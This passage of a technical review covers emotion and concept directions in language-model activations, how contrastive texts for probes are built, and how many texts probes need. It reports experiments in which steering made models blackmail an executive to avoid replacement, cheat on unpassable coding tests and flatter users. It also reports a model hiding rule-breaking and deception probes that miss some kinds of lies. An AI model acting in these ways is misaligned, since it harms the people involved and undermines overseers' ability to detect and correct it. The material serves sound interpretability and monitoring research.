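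Next, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 212-point gain raises an even chance of winning to 77 percent. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well that vector's readings had predicted the model's choices.

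There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, most of the pattern may reflect how pleasant or unpleasant each emotion is, since the correlation between a vector and preference tended to be higher for more pleasant emotions (a correlation of 0.76). Second, some of the change in preference may have occurred because the steering interfered with the model's processing of the activity itself. The steering was very strong, with each added vector half as long as a typical activation. In a separate test at that strength, the researchers added the "blissful" vector while asking the model to describe defrauding elderly people, and the reply celebrated brightening someone's day without mentioning fraud.

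Much weaker steering changed misaligned behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The test used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognises the scenario as a test. Without steering, the early version resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 percent of the typical activation length raised this to 72 percent, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, steering at 10 percent raised the rate of cheating from about 5 percent with "desperate" subtracted to about 70 percent with it added. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs.

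Valence alone can't explain the blackmail results, since adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both reduced the blackmail rate. The general disturbance from adding any vector can't explain them either, because some vectors raised the rate and others lowered it.

### Whose emotion, and for how long

Sofroniew and colleagues also generated conversations in which the human and the assistant feel different emotions. They used these to compute one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's emotion. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. Whether the speaker was the human or the assistant made little difference. We would expect this under the role-and-filler scheme if "current speaker" and "other speaker" were roles.

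The story vectors were closer to the current-speaker vectors than to the others, which supports using story vectors on the model's own replies. But they may miss what the user feels when applied to the assistant's turn.

The readings are also short-lived. They follow the emotion most relevant to the next stretch of text, so when Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotion. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hide their emotion or talk about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of fifteen 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. On natural documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks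 of the synthetic dialogues. They found no persistent emotional state for the assistant, though one might exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of emotional humans, together with the internal representations that produce it, and don't claim that the model feels anything. They expect that the vectors still contain confounds from the stories. Hollowell's results suggest that physical sensations, which the story prompt asks for, are one such confound. In Gemma, sixteen vectors for varieties of fear shared so many of their top passages that Hollowell compares them to a single racing-heart detector.

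### Replications

*Gemotions* repeated the study on Gemma4-31B, a newer open model, using a version compressed to four bits per weight. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote the 171,000 stories. At all eleven layers examined, the main axis again ran from unpleasant to pleasant. The second axis ran from stubborn and vindictive to serene and nostalgic, which doesn't clearly match arousal.

The steering result was weak. Gemma used blackmail in 86 percent of trials without steering, 89 percent with "desperate" added, 91 percent with "calm" subtracted and 82 percent with "calm" added. These rates are in the expected order, and *Gemotions* presents them as a demonstration of causal influence. But each condition had only 100 trials, and even the largest gap, nine points, would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. The evidence for the causal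 claims about blackmail therefore still comes mainly from Claude.

Valence has replicated well. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, and Hollowell found 0.72 in Gemma 2. Arousal is less stable. In both Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, its correlation reached 0.45 with stories that Gemma wrote but stayed below 0.21 with stories that Apertus wrote. Hollowell got 0.67, close to the original, but only with the full set of emotions and in later layers, and so doesn't count it as replicated.

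Hollowell also repeated the calculation on Gemma's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. The correlation was 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Much of the emotional geometry therefore comes from which words the stories contain, so it is poor evidence that the model infers what a character feels.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small Qwen models need such directions to classify tweets as positive or negative. The eight emotion vectors came from an existing labelled dataset instead of synthetic stories. A probe that used only the eight emotion readings classified the tweets with 89 to 91 percent accuracy. Removing all eight directions from the activations lowered the models' accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than removing random directions did, with the overall size of the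 change matched. On film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and not statistically significant. The models therefore barely depended on the emotion directions for this task, even though the directions held plenty of information about sentiment. The result may not hold for Claude or for tasks other than classification.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes a different interpretation of the vectors. The model may represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector for desperation would pick up part of the representation of being trapped. Steering with the vector would work only to the extent that it overlaps with that representation.

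Peiris draws on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose during the failed attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that the readings tracked whether the model had a way forward. But a person who mistakenly believed the proof would also be satisfied, so the episode fits both interpretations. Another finding supports Peiris more clearly. Steering towards paranoia, an emotion, had the same effect on how often the model took destructive actions as steering towards perfectionism, a personality trait.

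The design of the stories can't resolve this question, because the shared premises fix only one line of each story and the prompt lets the writer convey emotion through circumstances. For example, one "desperate" story includes a bounced rent cheque and a trip to the pawn shop, and "bankrupt" is among the words that the "desperate" vector makes most likely.

Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos hid its rule-breaking. Anthropic reported sparse autoencoder features for these episodes but no emotion readings. If the emotion readings don't change while features for concealment are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of misconduct. A complementary test would rewrite the stories so that every circumstance stays the same and only the character's reaction varies.

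## Writing the contrasting texts

Whether a vector stands for desperation or for being trapped depends on how the stories were written. If desperate characters are always trapped and the others never are, no later calculation on those stories can fully separate the two concepts.

### Five ways to build a pair

The table shows the main types of contrast pair, with dishonesty as the concept in each example. The instructions in the second row are a standard pair, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used as its baseline. The other rows are invented.

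| Type of pair | Dishonest side | Honest side |
|---|---|---|
| One word changed | The capital of France is Rome. | The capital of France is Paris. |
| Same text, opposite instructions | "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world." The blue whale is the… | "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The blue whale is the… |
| Same question, opposite answers | You dented a hired car. Do you (A) report it or (B) hide it? B | The same question, then A |
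| Stories from a shared setup | A mechanic notices a bolt he forgot to tighten and tells the owner the car is ready. | The mechanic notices the same bolt and tells the owner he needs another hour. |
| A single pair of prompts | I lie to people | I tell people the truth |

Changing one word in a text keeps its length, topic and tone almost the same. The two versions still differ in that word, so each word should appear equally often on both sides of the dataset. For example, if "Rome" appears in a false sentence, it should also appear in a true sentence about Italy. This method only suits concepts that can be added or removed by changing one word. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses a looser version, in which Claude Sonnet 5 writes an opening with two completions, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't.

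In 2023, Zou and colleagues instructed a model to be honest in one text and dishonest in the other. They put the same statement in the model's reply after each instruction and recorded activations only from the reply, so the activations came from identical words. Natarajan and colleagues also left out the last five tokens, so that the probe couldn't learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

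However, the result depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, sets of facts, layers and token choices. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 percent. Following an order to deceive may also differ from deceiving unprompted. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did no better than chance on spontaneous ones. Probes trained on spontaneous deception did much better on instructed deception, and the best were nearly perfectly accurate.

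One way to write contrasting texts is to give the same question opposite answers, as Panickssery and colleagues do with multiple-choice questions. These pairs are easy to write and check because the two texts differ only in the last letter. But *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that templates built around an explicit answer label can capture shortcuts.

Stories suit concepts that take a paragraph to show, such as manipulation or loyalty. For each pair of stories, Scherbakov and colleagues have the writing model first produce a protagonist, some shared constraints and a one-sentence setup, and then write both stories from them. The researcher supplies only a sentence or two defining the contrast. To contrast genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, for example, the researcher specifies that one agent works towards the intended objective while the other exploits the reward system for credit. The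 drawback is that two stories of 200 to 400 words can differ in many ways besides the concept.

A single pair of prompts takes little effort to write, but there are no other pairs to cancel out its accidental differences. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the wording matters, using directions for whether a prompt looks like a test. He wrapped identical tasks in six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, which gave 36 directions. Directions from the same two framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different framings averaged 0.37. A single task gave nearly the same direction as the full set, so adding tasks would not have revealed the problem. It helps to write several framings and average over them.

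Wording may matter less for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors made by applying seven prompt types to the same data. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average steering effects were similar.

### What to put on the other side

The texts without the concept can express its opposite, be neutral, or express many other concepts. An opposite gives the direction a clear meaning at both ends, but it leaves open which end is responsible for a reading. The difference between deceptive and honest texts is a sum of two steps:

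$$\bar h_{\text{dec}} - \bar h_{\text{hon}} = (\bar h_{\text{dec}} - \bar h_{\text{neu}}) + (\bar h_{\text{neu}} - \bar h_{\text{hon}})$$

Adding neutral texts to the honest and deceptive ones lets the researcher compare two steps along the direction, from deceptive to neutral and from neutral to honest. If the second step is much larger, the direction mostly measures how conspicuously honest a text is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this structure, with truthful, deceptive and neutral instructions.

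Neutral texts are a natural choice for a monitor because most of the text it processes will be neutral. But they can differ from deceptive texts in many ways besides deception. A story about a fraud, unlike a recipe, has conflict, money and a victim. A better neutral text has the same people and money but no occasion to deceive.

Sofroniew and colleagues contrasted each emotion with the average of many others. This method needs fewer texts because each text also serves as a comparison for all the other concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues object that most of the other emotions are negative, so a vector for "calm" largely measures pleasantness, and that the vector's meaning changes whenever the list of emotions does.

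As a toy example, let the first number in each pair stand for pleasantness and the second for relaxation, and let calm be (0.6, 0.8). If the other emotions average (−0.5, 0), subtracting that average from calm gives (1.1, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with pleasantness. With a more cheerful list that averages (0.5, 0), the difference is (0.1, 0.8) and the similarity falls to 0.12. Using anxiety, at (−0.6, −0.8), as the comparison gives 0.6, the same as for calm itself. To remove pleasantness altogether, the researcher would need a comparison as pleasant as calm but not relaxed, such as excitement at (0.6, −0.8). The comparison should therefore share whatever the direction is supposed to ignore, which means the dictionary opposite is not always the best choice.

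### One concept, several directions

The meaning of "honesty" depends on what it is contrasted with. It means not trying to mislead anyone when the contrast is deception, but admitting the limits of what one knows or can do when the contrast is overclaiming. These meanings differ because people can overclaim sincerely.

Scherbakov and colleagues treat a pair of contrasting concepts, rather than a single concept, as the unit. One of their directions contrasts "intellectual honesty about limits" with overclaiming. They steered Qwen3-8B with it while a user asked why they should pick this model over its competitors. The model offered to discuss its capabilities and limitations when steered towards honesty, but called itself "the ultimate genius" and boasted of prestigious awards when steered towards overclaiming. We couldn't infer much from either reply about whether the model was hiding something.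 When they clustered their vectors, honesty and owning up to mistakes formed one family, while admitting ignorance formed another.

Natarajan and colleagues found similar divisions within deception. They wrote instruction pairs for sixteen types of deception and compared the resulting probes' scores on the same replies. The probes for exaggeration, evasion and white lies gave similar scores, while the probe for overt lies was grouped with those for bluffing and concealment. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson answering a question about the 737 MAX. The baseline probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but the overt-lie probe correctly marked it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline probe may respond when the model departs from what its role calls for.

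A direction can also fail on a type of lie missing from its texts. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published deception direction for Llama 3.3 70B from the activations of eight deceptive and seven honest characters that the model played. All the deceptive characters lied by controlling what they disclosed. The researchers then tested the direction on lies in which the model denied knowing an answer it knew. The AUROC was 0.148, so the direction usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies.

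### Confounds and how to remove them

Al Zami and colleagues then added characters who falsely claim not to know things, along with honest counterparts. Adding them made the contrast better at ranking these lies, but mainly because it responded to the wording of denials. A direction built from the new characters alone flagged nearly every "I do not know", true or false. When the lies and the honest denials used the same sentence, none of the character-based directions at Llama's middle layer distinguished them better than random directions could.

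Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by scripting the replies. They put the same two denials after 60 questions the model could answer, where the denials were lies, and 60 that nobody could answer, where they were honest. The resulting direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But the two groups of questions also differed in their text. A text classifier identified a question's group 95 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time after they matched the questions in pairs.

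A classifier that uses only the words is a good first check on any set of texts. Scherbakov and colleagues ran one on their English stories, which share setups, and its median AUROC was 0.986. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the stories about hiding one. They then replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of ten concepts with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and recomputed the directions. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals, while the one for pushing utilitarian views fell to 0.78. Most of these directions therefore don't depend on a few marker words, though less distinctive words could still contribute.

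Some words are a normal part of expressing a concept, and banning them all would make the texts strange. Adding hard negatives, which use the same words without expressing the concept, is better. If the concept is admitting a mistake, for example, a hard negative could be "Sorry, the system must have been down", said by someone who forgot to send a file and is using the apology to hide the error.

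Text length can be a confound, which the researcher can check by comparing word counts between the groups. The prompt should set a narrow word-count range, and the researcher can discard pairs that still differ in length.

**Topic.** Using the same setup for both texts in a pair removes most differences in topic between them. Across the whole set, both groups should cover the same kinds of situation equally often. Checkervarty's more detailed prompt lists the kinds of conversation, describes what each class of reply does in each, and assigns every request to one kind in rotation. If the pairs for two directions share content, the directions can look alike when they are not. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) avoids this by using pairs for sycophancy that share no content with its pairs for false statements.

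**Tone.** Differences in tone often come with differences in medium or audience. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly results with a text to a friend about the same quarter. A direction found from such pairs could detect emails rather than formality. Using two emails to the same person, one formal and one casual, avoids this problem. When tone is not the concept of interest, both groups need the same mixture of warm, flat and angry texts.

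**Stock phrases of the writing model.** A model's favourite phrase cancels out if it appears equally on both sides of the contrast, but a model may write villains in one style and honest people in another. Comparing directions from different writing models can help reveal this. Scherbakov and colleagues used two models, and directions from one model's stories classified the other's almost perfectly. However, the median cosine similarity between the two models' directions was only about 0.87, compared with about 0.95 between the direction from a held-out language and the direction from the rest. Mixing stories from different models dilutes these habits but can't remove those that the models share.

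**Words that name the concept.** The prompt can ban the word itself, as in the emotion study, and hard negatives can discourage the probe from relying on related words. Hazenoot and colleagues' sentences include 500 per topic selected by keyword search regardless of meaning, so "green" may describe a traffic light.

**Position of the answer.** If the dishonest option is always B, the direction partly represents the letter B. Swapping the options reveals this, because the score then follows the letter. Using every question in both orders fixes the problem. If the concept contributes $c$ and the letter contributes $p$, one order gives $c + p$ and the other gives $c - p$, so the average is $c$.

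### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for overclaiming and gives a writing model this prompt:

> Write four pairs of short statements that speakers could make about their own work or abilities. Before each pair, write a one-sentence setup that gives the facts. In the overclaiming statement, the speaker claims more ability, certainty or success than the facts support. In the accurate statement, the speaker claims exactly what the facts support. For example, if the setup is "A gardener tried a fertiliser on two plants, and one grew well", the overclaiming statement could be "Both of my plants grew well" and the accurate statement could be "One of my plants grew well". Vary the speakers and situations. Do not use the words "overclaim", "exaggerate", "honest" or "accurate" in the statements.

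The model might return these pairs:

| Setup | Overclaiming | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| After a term of Spanish, a student can order a meal but can't follow the news. | After this term I can follow the news in Spanish. | After this term I can order a meal in Spanish. |
| A pundit called three of the last six elections correctly. | I call every single election, and nobody else comes close! | I called three of the last six elections correctly. |
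| A nurse used a new dressing on two patients, and it worked on both. | It works on everyone. | I can't be certain, but as far as I can tell this dressing may have helped the two patients I have used it on. |
| A tester checked only an app's menu and found no bugs. | I checked, and there are no bugs in the app. | I checked, and there are no bugs in the menu. |

The student's and the tester's pairs are sound. The pundit's pair also differs in tone, because only the overclaiming version boasts. In the nurse's pair, the accurate version has six times as many words and is full of stock hedges. If hundreds of pairs had these faults, the direction would partly represent boasting and the absence of hedges. It could then miss a coding agent that calmly reports that tests passed when it never ran them. The "ultimate genius" reply suggests that Scherbakov and colleagues' direction may also partly represent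 boasting.

The researcher adds a line to the prompt asking for the same tone in both statements and a difference of at most two words in length, and gets these repairs:

| Speaker | Overclaiming | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Pundit | I called all of the last six elections correctly. | I called three of the last six elections correctly. |
| Nurse | After two patients, I know this dressing works on everyone. | After two patients, I know this dressing worked on both. |

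One remaining confound is that overclaiming statements tend to contain words like "all" and "everyone", so the set also needs accurate statements with those words. For example, "I called all of the last six elections correctly" is an overclaim in one setup but accurate in another where the pundit did call all six. The model under study must read the setup along with the statement, since only the setup shows whether the statement is accurate.

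The overclaiming statements are also false or unsupported, so the direction could represent falsehood in general. The group without overclaiming should therefore include false statements that claim too little, such as "I called none of the last six elections correctly" from the pundit who called three. If these still score as high as the overclaiming statements, the direction probably represents falsehood.

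## How many texts are needed, and how far the recipe scales

The number of texts needed depends partly on what the direction is for. A few dozen may be enough to tell two groups of texts apart, but two researchers who each write a few dozen can end up with quite different directions. The number also depends on the concept. Checkervarty cites work by Liu and colleagues in which truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, while some of Checkervarty's own instruction-following probes were still improving at 590.

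### How accuracy grows with the number of texts

Checkervarty compared three concepts under the same conditions. A situation is high-stakes if a lot could go wrong, a reply is harmful if it could hurt a person, and a reply follows instructions if it does what the user asked. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the high-stakes concept and its four test sets. The three concepts had 14 test sets in total, with 6,462 conversations. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them, with eight random draws at each size. The probes read the activations of four other models, mainly Gemma 3 27B.

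On Gemma, when the prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction following, the drop was between 0.076 and 0.208, depending on which model wrote the texts.

To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

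$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here $A(n)$ is the AUROC after training on $n$ texts, $L$ is the level where the curve starts, $U$ is the level it approaches, and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, $m$, is the number of texts needed to raise the AUROC halfway from $L$ to $U$. Its median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

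Suppose that $L = 0.5$, $U = 0.98$ and $k = 1$ for two concepts with these half-gain sizes. With 80 texts, the faster concept reaches

$$0.5 + \frac{0.48}{1 + 22/80} \approx 0.88$$

and the slower one reaches

$$0.5 + \frac{0.48}{1 + 164/80} \approx 0.66$$

The curve depends on $n$ only through $n/m$, so the slower concept needs about 600 texts to reach 0.88. With $k = 1$, getting 90 percent of the gain takes nine times as many texts as getting half of it, or about 200 for the faster concept and 1,500 for the slower one.

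The choice of test set, especially the concept it belonged to, explained 42 to 45 percent of the variation in the log of half-gain size. The writing model, the probed model and the amount of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10 percent. Individual estimates are rough, because the confidence interval for $m$ spanned more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves that rose. Checkervarty also assigned no half-gain size to 68 flat curves, so the median of 164 leaves out the cases where more data didn't help. Of the flat curves, 49 came from instruction-following sets that never got beyond chance.

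The numbers may also differ for other kinds of probe. Checkervarty used a probe that weights some tokens more than others. McKenzie and colleagues found that such probes need a minimum amount of data to perform best, and that a probe on the unweighted average of a text's activations does better with small datasets.

More texts cannot raise $U$. When Checkervarty trained probes on real conversations of the same kind as the test set, the fitted $U$ was 0.99 to 1.00 for all three concepts. With synthetic conversations of the same kind, it was 0.84 to 0.96, and lowest for instruction following. Better prompts can close some of this gap. For each of six test sets, Claude Opus 5 read the conversations and wrote five prompts. The choice of prompt changed the final AUROC by as much as 0.23, but the half-gain sizes for prompts that stayed close to the test set agreed to within about 20 percent. If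 a curve levels off too low, it therefore makes sense to rewrite the prompt before generating more texts.

A small pilot can also favour the wrong model to write the texts. For instruction following with 80 conversations, texts by Llama 3.3 70B gave an AUROC of 0.80 and texts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 0.72. With 590 conversations, DeepSeek's texts gave 0.93 and Llama's gave 0.88.

### Why some concepts need many kinds of text

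The half-gain size may be large because instruction following is harder to learn. It may also be large because instruction following covers more kinds of conversation, and training the probe on one kind helps it little on the others. Checkervarty distinguished between these explanations with a coverage test.

The test treats each test set as one kind of conversation. The four high-stakes kinds are general chats, medical records, dialogues between doctors and patients, and agents calling software tools. The six kinds for instruction following are each a different way to fail:

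- refusing a harmless request
- answering with a stereotype instead of what the context says
- contradicting a document the user supplied
- embellishing a text
- answering an earlier question again, using an outdated document
- answering an earlier question again in an ordinary chat

For each kind of text, Checkervarty drew three learning curves: one from training texts of that kind only, one from the whole mixed set, and one from the mixed set without that kind. The transfer AUROC is the score of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The table gives the medians for synthetic texts.

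| | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain left without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| Transfer AUROC | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Instruction following is only slightly harder than the other concepts within a single kind of text, but the gap widens when the kinds are mixed. For each test set, Checkervarty divided the half-gain size for mixed kinds by the one for the matching kind. The median ratio was 1.2 for high-stakes situations, 2.1 for harmful replies and 5.3 for instruction following. (These are medians of the individual ratios, so they differ from the ratios of the medians in the table.) A ratio of 1 means that a text of any kind is as useful as one of the matching kind. With six equally common kinds, a ratio of 6 means that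 only the matching sixth of the set helps. Checkervarty estimates that poor coverage accounts for 79 percent of the gap between instruction following and the other two concepts on synthetic texts, and 66 percent on real ones.

For high-stakes situations, adding more kinds of examples to the training set hardly matters, and a probe trained on medical records can score a tool-calling agent. For instruction following, the training set has to include every kind. Probes trained on real examples of needless refusal scored near chance on the other five failures. Refusals have stock phrases that don't appear in, for example, out-of-date answers. It's also possible that the model has no single representation of following instructions, and that the researcher has given one name to six different things.

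A concept's kinds can transfer well without sharing a single direction. When Checkervarty computed a difference of means for each kind, the directions were about as close to right angles for high-stakes situations as for instruction following. A low cosine similarity between two directions doesn't prove that one would fail on the other's texts, because a small overlap can be enough. Suppose the averages of one kind's two classes lie 10 units apart, and we score the texts along a direction from another kind that has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the line between those averages. The average scores are then 2 units apart. If scores within each class have a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC is above 0.99, but if the standard deviation is 2, it is about 0.76.

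The list of kinds is a human choice, based here on the available test sets, and a different list would give different ratios. The three concepts ranked in the same order on real conversations, but the transfer AUROC was lower for all of them, at 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

### Classifying well without a stable direction

AUROC can level off with far fewer texts than the direction needs to become stable. Scherbakov and colleagues measured AUROC and the direction's stability for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, using 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, written by two models in five languages and ten genres. With eight stories per side, the difference of means separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two directions computed from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC was 0.985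 to 0.997 and the cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

A simple model of sampling noise accounts for these numbers. Let $v$ be the direction that an unlimited supply of stories would give. An estimate from $N$ stories per side equals $v$ plus a random error whose squared length is about $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much individual stories vary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two such errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to $v$. The cosine similarity between two independent estimates is then about

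$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/N} = \frac{N}{N + c}, \qquad c = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

An agreement of 0.43 at $N = 8$ means $c$ is about 10.6. With that value, the formula predicts an agreement of 0.92 at $N = 128$, which is in the middle of the measured range.

The same model explains why the unstable directions classify well. If two estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.66$ with $v$, so the group averages are about two thirds as far apart along either estimate as along $v$. If that distance is 3 along $v$ and texts within each group have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the AUROC is 0.98 along $v$ and still 0.92 along either estimate.

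These comparisons drew the stories for the two sides independently. In a separate comparison, Scherbakov and colleagues kept each story with its partner from the same setup, and directions from different sets of 250 pairs agreed at 0.988 to 0.990, which gives a $c$ of about 2.8. If the formula holds for both comparisons, matching the stories reduces the noise as much as writing nearly four times as many stories, because differences in setting, language and genre cancel within each pair.

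*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found similar numbers for a different type of text, multiple-choice questions on 36 behaviours, using Llama 2 7B. For most behaviours, a direction from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs brought it above 0.95. The smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, so directions from two independent sets of pairs would be less similar.

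Instability matters little for classifying texts like the training texts, but it is a serious problem when comparing the directions of two concepts, because noise alone can make two directions for the same concept look different. It also matters for steering. In one experiment in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), directions from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased.

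Several concepts that matter for AI safety settle more slowly than others. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and pursuing the true goal versus pursuing a proxy for it were among the slowest 5 percent of pairs in every model. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a direction settles faster when the two sides use more different words. Fast convergence may therefore mean that the direction partly measures vocabulary, so it isn't a sign of quality. A pilot with eight stories per side helps predict which pairs will be slow. Across pairs, the pilot's AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with how well larger samples agreed.

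Stability also doesn't show that the direction is right. When both samples mix stories from the two writing models, 500 stories per side are enough for the directions to reach an agreement of 0.994. Directions from one model's stories agree much less with directions from the other's (0.87), because the two models write differently, and more stories from either model would not raise that agreement.

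### A thousand concepts at once

Writing all the stories cost about $500, and recording their activations took 5 to 7 hours per model on a single H200 data-centre graphics processor. Scherbakov and colleagues suggest the approach could extend to millions of concepts. At the same price per story, a million pairs would cost about $480,000, or roughly $61,000 with 128 stories per side. Someone would still have to define every pair in a sentence or two and check that the stories match the definition.

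Several tests suggest that the directions work. In one, Scherbakov and colleagues left out all stories from one language, genre or writing model, computed the direction from the rest, and classified the stories they had left out. The median AUROC was at least 0.997 for a new language, 0.999 for a new genre and 0.993 for a new writing model. A classifier that counted words did almost as well on the English stories, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The language result is the strongest, since English marker words don't appear in Mandarin stories, but their translations do, and a model may represent a word and its translation in much the same way.

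To test on real text, the researchers used 128,000 chatbot exchanges and 128,000 web passages. For each side of each pair, they kept the 128 texts with the highest readings, marked the words where the reading was most extreme, and asked another language model whether those words expressed the concept. It found at least one clear case in about half of the texts. In every model, each pair had at least one confirmed example, and all but 6 to 11 of the 1,036 pairs had at least 16.

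This shows that the highest readings often occur in relevant text, but that isn't enough for a monitor. The 128 texts are the top 0.1 percent, so the test doesn't measure how many examples the direction missed or how many false alarms a practical cut-off would raise. The figure of half is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would approve texts picked at random, which could be often for a contrast as common as formal versus casual language.

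Steering also moved replies towards the intended side on average, with a score of about 1.2 out of 2 at the best settings. But at the highest strength, 47 percent of Qwen3-8B's replies steered towards the opposite concept became repetitive.

The 1,036 named directions are far from independent. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that four directions account for half of the variation among them, and 46 account for 90 percent. The largest of these runs from breaking trust to earning it, or more generally from bad to good. The direction for warmth versus coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the one for empathy versus indifference. With this many stories, the two are measurably distinct, but a high reading on one will usually come with a high reading on the other. Anyone who searches all 1,036 readings for the largest change should therefore expect to find several related names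 and be slow to pick one as the explanation.

### When only a few real examples exist

Sometimes a developer has only a handful of confirmed cases of misbehaviour but thousands of ordinary conversations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) simulated this by detecting spam emails with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

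Using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared. For a difference of means, we can work out how much extra negatives can help. If individual texts vary equally in both groups, the squared error of the direction is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. Three of each gives 0.67. Three positives and 1,750 negatives give 0.33, so the extra negatives halve the error, as doubling both groups would. No number of negatives can do better than that. The benefit also didn't clearly carry over to spam in text messages, where the AUROC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by 0.031.

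Tyagi and Heimersheim then had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of spam emails this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Tripling worked best on average across all 13 types of probe. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails to start from.

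They suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the writing model, and when they read the synthetic emails, some were very similar to each other. Style is a particular danger here because only the positives are synthetic. Suppose the writing model's style adds a vector $s$ to the activation of every text it writes. If synthetic texts bring the positives to $u$ times their original number, the difference of means contains

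$$\frac{u - 1}{u}\, s$$

This is $0.5s$ at twice the number and $0.95s$ at twenty times. The new emails also add little information about spam, because they all come from the same few originals. Performance dropped most for probes that classify by similarity to each group's average, which fits this explanation. But probes built on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even at twenty times the number.

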